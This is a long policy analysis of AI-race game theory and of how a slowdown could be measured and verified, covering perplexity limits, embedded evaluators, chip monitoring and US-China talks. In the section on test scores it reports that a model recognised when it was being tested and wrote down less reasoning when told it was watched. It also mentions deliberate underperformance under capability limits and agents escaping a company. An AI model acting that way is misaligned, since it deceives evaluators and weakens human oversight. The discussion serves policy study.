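The model produces four outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both countries pause because the harm from a catastrophe would far outweigh anything either could gain. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

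For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the original boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9.

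The Trust region is much wider here than in the worked example because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. A country that pauses while its equal rival races only cuts the shared risk from 15% to about 12%. In the worked example, pausing alone cuts it from about 28% to 15%, so a country has more reason to do it there.

Subversion is the most worrying outcome for a country that is ahead and wants to be careful. Suppose C is 3 and the leader would win 85% of the time if both sides took the same precautions. By the same formulas, the leader pauses even if the follower races, and the follower races even if the leader pauses. The leader still wins about 56% of the time, but the follower's chance rises from 15% to about 44%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this result.

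### When fear does not slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher, reached a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which he first posted in December 2025. The paper starts at a later point, when two countries are already racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human intellectual work. Each country must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so.

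Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the damage from a catastrophe. If the loser gets nothing, the country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. Both bear the expected damage, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a country compares deploying first with losing. Deploying first is better whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is.

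Suppose I is 1 and AGI is 85% likely to be safe. Each country then prefers to go first once V exceeds 1.18. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (1 + 0.15D)/0.85, which is about 2.9 when D is 10 and 18.8 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where rational countries deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe raises only the second threshold, so it widens the region without making any country wait.

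Under nuclear deterrence, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive if its rival does the same, whereas a country that waits in Tan's race remains exposed to its rival's mistakes.

Countries or companies that consider themselves more careful than their rivals have an extra reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, going first seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The worse the catastrophe, the more valuable that reduction looks. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If several developers each believe they are the safest, they all speed up, even though at most one of them can be right.

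Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter rivals from racing. The events of 2026 do not entirely fit this prediction. According to Axios, Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. But one company's pause is weak evidence about what rivals would do near the end of a race, when Tan expects the temptation to be greatest.

### Whether one side's restraint lowers the shared risk

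Roussel and Tan disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back. Suppose, in the worked example, that the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one side races or both do. Against a rival that races, a side now gets 0.425 − 0.15C by racing and 0.085 − 0.15C by pausing. Racing is better by 0.34 for any value of C, which is Tan's result.

If its rival pauses, a side still prefers to pause when C is above 1.77, because a joint pause removes the risk completely. So even if one side achieves nothing by pausing alone, a severe enough danger produces a trust dilemma, and an agreement to pause could still hold. Tan's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that somebody will deploy. It explains well why fear fails to stop people who are convinced the race will continue, but it is weaker evidence that they could not agree to end it.

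Tan contrasts his work with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. They looked at the stage before a race begins and found that cooperation could be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeded the advantage of going first. Both results can be right, and if they are, an agreement gets harder to reach the longer governments wait.

How much one side's restraint lowers the risk depends on where the danger comes from. If agents could escape from any of several companies, as they did from OpenAI in July, each company that slows down removes one source of danger. If the main danger is the first superintelligence, one company's restraint matters less, because another will build it. If Kokotajlo is right that an American slowdown would also delay China, American restraint would lower the risk more.

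### Making trust possible

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But the same assumptions heighten the dangers that MIRI saw in a US national project, which were war, loss of control and tyranny. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power's army could also overcome its makers, or let the few people who controlled it end American democracy.

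Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma because all three dangers grow in a race. Their argument does not depend entirely on alignment being difficult, since the risks of war and tyranny remain even if the winner can control its AI. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage can reject the argument, but also has less reason to race.

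Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They conclude that imperfect verification is enough if it makes each side sufficiently confident that the other will hold back, and that the worse a race would be, the less confidence is necessary. The payoffs are invented, though, and with less favourable numbers a country may need to be 90% sure.

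Without that confidence, a government may race even though it fears the result. In another of their examples, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, they will go ahead. If they instead thought the chance of China building it was below 10%, they would hold back, even though the technology would be no safer.

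A country can build confidence by making a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back as long as the other country does. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a public promise alone would bind a country that believed its survival was at stake, and rely more on each side being able to see what the other is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that when a country races, its opponents become more likely to race. In a trust dilemma, a president who announces that whoever wins AI wins everything also gives other governments a reason to abandon a pause they would have preferred.

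### Changing the payoffs

If rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, confidence is not enough, and someone has to change what they gain or lose by racing. One of Tan's two suggestions is that a developer post a large sum of money before deploying AI and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. To remove the incentive to rush, the sum would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to one side. Tan admits this is impossible for a global disaster, but a smaller sum would still help.

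Alternatively, the winner could promise to share the prize. If both sides receive half, neither gains by going first. With I at 1, D at 10 and an 85% chance of safety, a 37.5% share for the loser would be enough. Sharing directly reduces the winner's advantage, but the loser would have to trust a country with overwhelming power to keep its promise.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (June 2026), Eduard Kapelko builds on Tan's model to propose a kind of voluntary tax on the race. A matchmaker would help companies find partners to share computing power, data and some discoveries with. Because these deals speed up AI, the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the faster progress (a Pigouvian tax) and spend the money on alignment research. It could exclude any company that used its contacts to make deals without paying.

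One attraction of the plan is that it needs no world government. Kapelko recognises that it fails if the research it funds also makes AI more capable, as much alignment research does. His formulas have another problem. The fee rises in proportion to the cost of a catastrophe, but a company will pay only if the fee is less than its gain from the deal. If the possible catastrophe is very large, the correct fee is more than any company would pay, so there are no deals and no money for research. With a lower fee, the matchmaker would speed up the race it was meant to calm. The scheme might suit moderate dangers, but not the ones that most worry people who want AI to slow down.

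### More than two players, and none of them united

Roussel and colleagues defend assuming two players by arguing that a few places hold most of the necessary computers and experts. This is reasonable for the next few years if the players are the United States and China. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes could not compete today, but cheaper training would bring more of them into the race.

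With many players, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five companies agree to pause and each is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, the firms in this model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also put more into speed overall when the same total resources are spread over more firms. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger in some circumstances, but they would concentrate power in fewer hands.

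The people within a country or company also have different interests, so an agreement that benefits both countries could fail because it does not benefit the people who have to sign it. Roussel and colleagues note that American politicians face elections every few years and may make short-term choices that harm the country later. A company's chief executive may want to slow down while its investors do not. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the companies' investors are betting on speed and so will not let them hold back. A reader of the forum post on the prisoner's dilemma added that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning far more than the rest of the country does.

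### Rivals who disagree about the danger

The models usually assume that everyone knows the cost and likelihood of a catastrophe. In reality, the rivals have to guess, and they may guess differently. Suppose one side in the worked example believes that C is 1 and the other believes it is 3. The less worried side will race and the more worried side will pause, whatever the other does. If they avoid a catastrophe, the less worried side wins nine times out of ten.

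In this case the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is, so neither needs to trust the other more. If the less worried side came to share its rival's estimate of the danger, both would pause. Research that convinced a sceptical government of the danger could then achieve as much as a treaty, and research showing that the danger is small would remove the reason for a treaty.

Roussel and colleagues believe a moratorium is becoming more feasible because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But in their model, the opinions of the people who decide whether a country races matter most, and in September 2026 the American president called fear of AI a hoax. Roussel and colleagues also say that competition still dominates relations between the main powers.

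### Choosing a slower pace

In Roussel and colleagues' model, countries can only pause or race. They expect that a third option, slower and more careful development, would be the best choice under "very specific circumstances", but they have not modelled it. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled that option for companies in a September 2026 paper prompted by Amodei's call for pacing.

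*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to full and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

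The firms race if the risk of disaster from racing is low. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can advance only as fast as safety does out of self-interest, without a regulator. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, as in a trust dilemma. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept to a safe pace half as fast. Both do better at the safe pace if racing brings the equivalent of more than a 10% yearly risk of disaster. Faster progress in safety makes the safe pace easier to sustain because the firms give up less by keeping to it.

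When one firm is ahead, it advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. A leader can therefore slow down in its own interest even while the follower goes at full speed.

But the firms in the model know exactly where the safe level is. MIRI's main objection to pacing is that nobody knows this, and without that knowledge the firms cannot tell when to slow down.

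Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. They find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams cannot react to one another, so they learn from information only when they are in a close contest. The newer result is more relevant to companies that release several models a year, since they can respond to one another. The older result still matters for the last stage of a race, when there may be no time to respond.

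### Companies a few months apart

A company that leads by a few months can slow down on its own for a while without falling behind. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its rival keeps working at the leader's old speed. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in three months. If the leader continues at half speed, the rival takes six months to catch up, and at 80% speed, 15 months. The leader can therefore slow down a little, see whether others follow, and speed up again if they don't. In most of these models, by contrast, each player's whole outcome depends on a single decision.

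A rival that has been learning from the leader may catch up more slowly as it gets closer, because it has less left to copy. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between two countries, finds that a leader will eventually lose the lead if it advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, unless the leader finishes first. Computing power also continues to grow during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier.

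In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much three competing AI laboratories could achieve through joint restraint. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 4%.

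In the model, each laboratory speeds up partly because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, but mainly because it wants to win. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the risk falls much less than under a common rule, because the others slow down only part of the way. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

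Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research. The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows steadily with time.

Its result nevertheless weakens the hope that a mild slowdown will be enough. Halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research delays the end point by only about four months, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. Gan's formula implies that the companies would have to cut that share from 50% to less than 0.1% to extend the time to the end point to 69 months. If the danger is as high as 75%, the pace that best serves the companies' joint interest is much closer to a halt than to a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

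## Whether a slower pace can be measured and verified

Rivals that would slow down if they trusted one another need to see what the others are doing. An agreement to slow down therefore needs a quantity to limit and someone who can measure it. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress directly, so a regulator would have to use a substitute, such as the computing power used to develop a model, its test scores, the share of research that AI does, or the time between models.

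Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* in September 2026 that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. The 1,224 frontier-company employees who signed an open letter in July were more hopeful. Their letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the world lacks the tools to pace the frontier and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

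### Computing power

The size of a training run, measured in operations (FLOP), is the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor can check a company's figure against purchase records, electricity bills and the chips' own logs. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, to be replaced by thresholds based on capability as dangerous models come to need less computation, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

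A company could stay under such a threshold by dividing one large run into several smaller ones. It could also train a large model and then use that model's answers to train a small one, a technique called distillation, so that the final model's training run looks small. A careful rule would count all the computation that contributed to a model, including the computation used for the larger model it was distilled from.

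Better methods would gradually undermine even such a rule, as they do MIRI's caps. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently.

### Test scores, research shares and release dates

Test scores are closer to what regulators care about. Fist and colleagues report that AI's abilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity, and a speed limit could in principle set a minimum doubling time. But tests become outdated. By the time of GPT-4, the benchmarks that researchers had used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 could barely distinguish between models. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

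A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the company may not have tried hard to bring the ability out or the model may have noticed the test. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A company under a capability limit would benefit from either kind of underperformance.

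The share of research that AI does, such as the 26% that Anthropic reported for August, depends on what counts as a piece of work and how much human supervision makes it count as human work. A company near a limit on that share could have engineers approve every step and then classify the work as human, and only people inside the company could tell that AI had done it.

Even an honestly reported share of automated work may not measure what matters most. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki warns that AI could cause a sudden change by discovering better pretraining algorithms. One such discovery might matter more than thousands of routine programming tasks. He attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mostly to earlier investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. A rule that limited only the automated share would therefore have missed most of that acceleration.

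The time between public releases is the easiest of these quantities for outsiders to see, but they can learn little from it. A company can use a model privately for months, or present a large advance as a minor update. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector would need to know when training finished and which model the company's researchers have used since.

### Pachocki's perplexity score

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models by how well they do this on text they have not seen. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is

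L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gives the first correct token a probability of 50% and the second 25% has a log-perplexity of about 1.04 and a perplexity of about 2.83. Lower is better.

ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* explains that ordinary perplexity cannot fall below 1, the score of a model that is always certain of the right token. OpenAI's figures are below 1 because they are log-perplexities, whose theoretical minimum is 0. The table converts them to ordinary perplexities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

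| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The averages in the last column are geometric means. All the scores come from a sample of OpenAI's internal code, so they are not comparable with scores on other text.

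Pachocki argues that these small-looking steps accompanied large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and models below 0.8 became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics. He acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this range is an extrapolation, not a proposed ceiling.

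He argues that this uncertainty supports the common limits he proposes. Developers might move past the first limit, for example, once they had a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. A perplexity limit is attractive because a company can measure perplexity during training, before it has tested the model for particular dangers.

But the score leaves out everything a company does after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, which made them much more capable without lowering perplexity. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Pachocki lists this weakness himself and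 proposes limits that combine perplexity with other measurements.

Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If a model copies a very long number and gets one digit wrong, its average score can be almost perfect even though the copy is useless. This objection matters more for judging reliability than for setting a limit, because an unreliable model can still be dangerous.

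Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average. Microsoft could report a directly comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests using bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total prediction error by the text's size in bytes, so the number of tokens no longer affects the result. Companies would still need a common test text.

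A limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. A developer could leave most computer code out of pretraining, score poorly on a test made of code, and add the missing skills later. To prevent this, an outside evaluator would have to choose the text, keep it secret and test the model after every stage of training. The size of the remaining steps is also uncertain. Nobody knows the best possible score on real text, and Pachocki expects each small improvement near it to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

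Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote. He suggested that securities law might prevent it from doing so until 14 December, when a restricted period after its stock market listing would end. Figures that can't be compared across companies would still show whether each developer was speeding up. Perplexity is therefore more useful as a warning signal than as the only limit on the pace of development.

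### What embedded evaluators can establish

Most of the evidence about pace is inside AI companies, in training logs, computing accounts and records of which models the researchers use. Amodei calls embedding evaluators in these companies the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He says these evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

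To verify a waiting period, an evaluator could record when training ended and check that the company's research tools did not use the new model too soon. To verify a limit on capability research, the evaluator could compare the company's accounts with its computer logs. METR recommends responding to an accident by reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

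None of this would prove that a model is safe. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, says testing a model from outside can show whether it can do something dangerous. Judging the whole system may also require access to its instructions, tools, permissions and logs. Even then, a serious risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that nobody tried. Ziegler adds that his team has not seen the catastrophic mixture of stealth and new ability that people fear.

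His comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC report. The article also examines Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. Examiners at large banks work inside the bank and can see its internal systems, much as embedded evaluators would. But Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, says examiners can also order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. Amodei's evaluators can investigate and publish, but they cannot stop a training run or a release.

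Hill says that if a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the arrangement is much like an internal compliance department. This is a fair criticism of the voluntary scheme. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would partly address it, because officials could then block a model based on evaluators' findings. But officials with that power could still supervise badly. Hill notes that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and that critics often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks.

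### Who had admitted evaluators by December 2026

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which Amodei confirmed in late November had begun. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing trials with non-profits that would pay their own costs.

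OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That month it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, that fear would make evaluation harder, because evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them.

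Other large American companies supported outside auditing through September's White House accord, but the accord does not settle who pays the auditors, what they may see or whom they report to. If an evaluator depends on a company for money, the company's American competitors have little reason to trust the evaluator's findings, and a foreign government has even less. An agreement with China would therefore need methods that do not depend on trusting either side's companies.

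### What arms-control treaties could count

Governments have faced this problem before, and they generally reached agreements more easily where they could see violations. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections on the ground. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate and how much spying it feared, rather than a technical calculation.

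The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, and both countries continued them for decades. A partial agreement on AI might similarly cover only the largest data centres while research continued elsewhere. The 1963 treaty was worthwhile because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and a limit on detectable training runs would be worthwhile if most of the danger came from them.

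Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The 1972 agreement capped launchers for long-range missiles, and each side could count the other's launchers with satellites. Aditya Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement this way. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions.

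SALT limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. AI developers with a fixed number of chips would have the same reason to get more out of each one. Amodei accepts that companies might be able to game limits on inputs. The comparison therefore supports counting chips to slow a race, but not to hold capability at a fixed level.

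The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows what can happen without inspection. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials learned much more after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

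Research on AI algorithms is more like biology than missile building, because a few dozen people can do it in ordinary offices and the same work can have harmless uses. Pasechnik's case suggests that protecting defectors and whistleblowers can uncover work that satellites don't detect. But he came forward about fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and the AI race could be over in much less time than that.

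### Watching chips and data centres

Large AI projects are at least easier to find than biological laboratories. According to The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90% of it.

- **Chip tracking.** Governments would register advanced chips and follow their sale and movement. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometres away. This would not reveal what the chip was doing, and older or smuggled chips might not answer at all.
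- **Power monitoring.** An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts. A cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft agreement would allow in private hands need about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home car charger. Power use also cannot reliably show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers.
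- **Data-centre inspection.** Inspectors would examine the computers' logs. They could also ask for saved copies of a model from several points in its training, repeat short sections themselves and check that the results match. This is strong evidence about a run the company has declared, but not about one it has hidden.

Inspection can expose the methods that each side most wants to protect. One possible solution is a chip that uses cryptography to certify how its owner used it without revealing the code or data. War on the Rocks describes monitoring data centres as fairly straightforward once inspectors have located them, and such chips as a further step.

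Better monitoring can add to the political problem as well as ease it. War on the Rocks argues that each increase in assurance may reveal more secrets, and that AI which helps inspectors find violations also helps them infer things they have no right to know. If governments limit access for this reason, more doubt remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand further inspections. The United States raised similar concerns in 2001 when it rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons, saying it would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets.

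False alarms would add to the doubt. To take invented numbers, suppose inspectors examine 1,000 large computing jobs a year, one of which is an illegal training run. If their method catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of innocent jobs, it will produce about 20 false alarms a year, and any one alarm will have only a 4% chance of being real. The inspectors would need a second, more intrusive check to find out whether an alarm was real. A detector that sounds accurate might therefore not be enough for a government deciding whether to resume a race.

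People who advise governments do not consider verification technology ready. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote the first US government-commissioned assessment of catastrophic AI risk. He told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that today's verification methods could not confidently confirm that China had stopped. One of the 23 recommendations from Fist and colleagues is to develop verification faster.

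A more modest agreement could begin earlier. War on the Rocks considers one under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor these runs, with no limit on their number. This would reduce the risk of surprise and give inspectors practice. It would appeal to countries that expect any lead to be temporary. A leading country that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive and lasting advantage would have little reason to accept, since declaring its runs would give its rival useful warning.

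### Antitrust law

American companies face a legal obstacle before they negotiate with anyone abroad. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of competitors that agree to limit what they produce. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic not to train stronger models could look like such an agreement.

A good motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agreed to slow down. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, leaving it to Congress to decide whether an industry should have less competition. AI companies could point out that they were limiting a shared danger, not protecting their prices, but they would still be taking a considerable legal risk.

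The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, that it does not intend to challenge an agreement. Such a letter would not stop a private plaintiff from suing for three times its losses, or bind competition authorities in Europe. This is why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver that would let companies agree on limits to the rate of progress. A waiver could also protect an ordinary cartel, so it would need to cover only safety limits that a public agency had approved and published.

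Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to other parts of the plan. Each company can admit evaluators or publish its own perplexity scores without an agreement, and rivals may lawfully lobby together for a law that slows all of them. If Congress set the limit, the companies would be obeying a statute and would not need a private agreement. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to legislate, and it is a serious barrier only until Congress acts.

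### Asking China to cooperate

Amodei describes four increasingly ambitious levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is the speed limit modelled on SALT. The more ambitious agreements are not always harder to verify. A ban on biological weapons would have the same verification problem as the 1975 convention. Inspectors might find a full pause easier to check than a speed limit, because any large training run would violate a pause, whereas a speed limit would require them to judge how much each permitted run had achieved.

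He wants this cooperation while the United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and while American companies do more to prevent Chinese developers from copying their models. Fist and colleagues also favour extending the American lead, partly because they expect it to increase US leverage in negotiations. This is plausible if China believes it can get something in return, but less so if the offer amounts to permanent second place, which Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing will refuse. Salib concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

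Sinha draws the opposite lesson from Roussel and colleagues' racing model, in which greater fear of a catastrophe can stop a country that is behind but a shortage of chips does not. He complains that Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident information with Beijing. The United States would lose little by sharing that information, and doing so might change how Chinese officials see the danger.

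Chip controls could help or hinder verification. They keep more of the world's computing power in places the United States can monitor. But they also encourage China to make its own chips and buy others through smugglers, and inspectors would find both kinds harder to trace.

Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, as calling Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude the country from global AI governance. The article is a reaction to one American executive's essay, not a negotiating position, but Amodei does propose barriers of the kind it criticizes. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser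 doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and cites research showing that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it.

The two governments have nevertheless kept talking. They held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that people, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, suggested a permanent forum that would meet every three months, with working groups on subjects such as biological risks, frontier models and notification of accidents.

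The visit produced a smaller version of this. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. In late November, Amodei welcomed the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but cited no agreed limit on training. A hotline can stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, and regular reports would help each side learn how seriously the other takes the danger, but these measures do not let either side check what the other is building.

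A formal treaty would also need the approval of two thirds of the US Senate. Jeremie Harris considers a treaty a non-starter for this reason and expects a deal only after an AI accident that kills people. A partial way around the problem is an agreement approved by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, which is how the 1972 SALT limits on missiles took effect.

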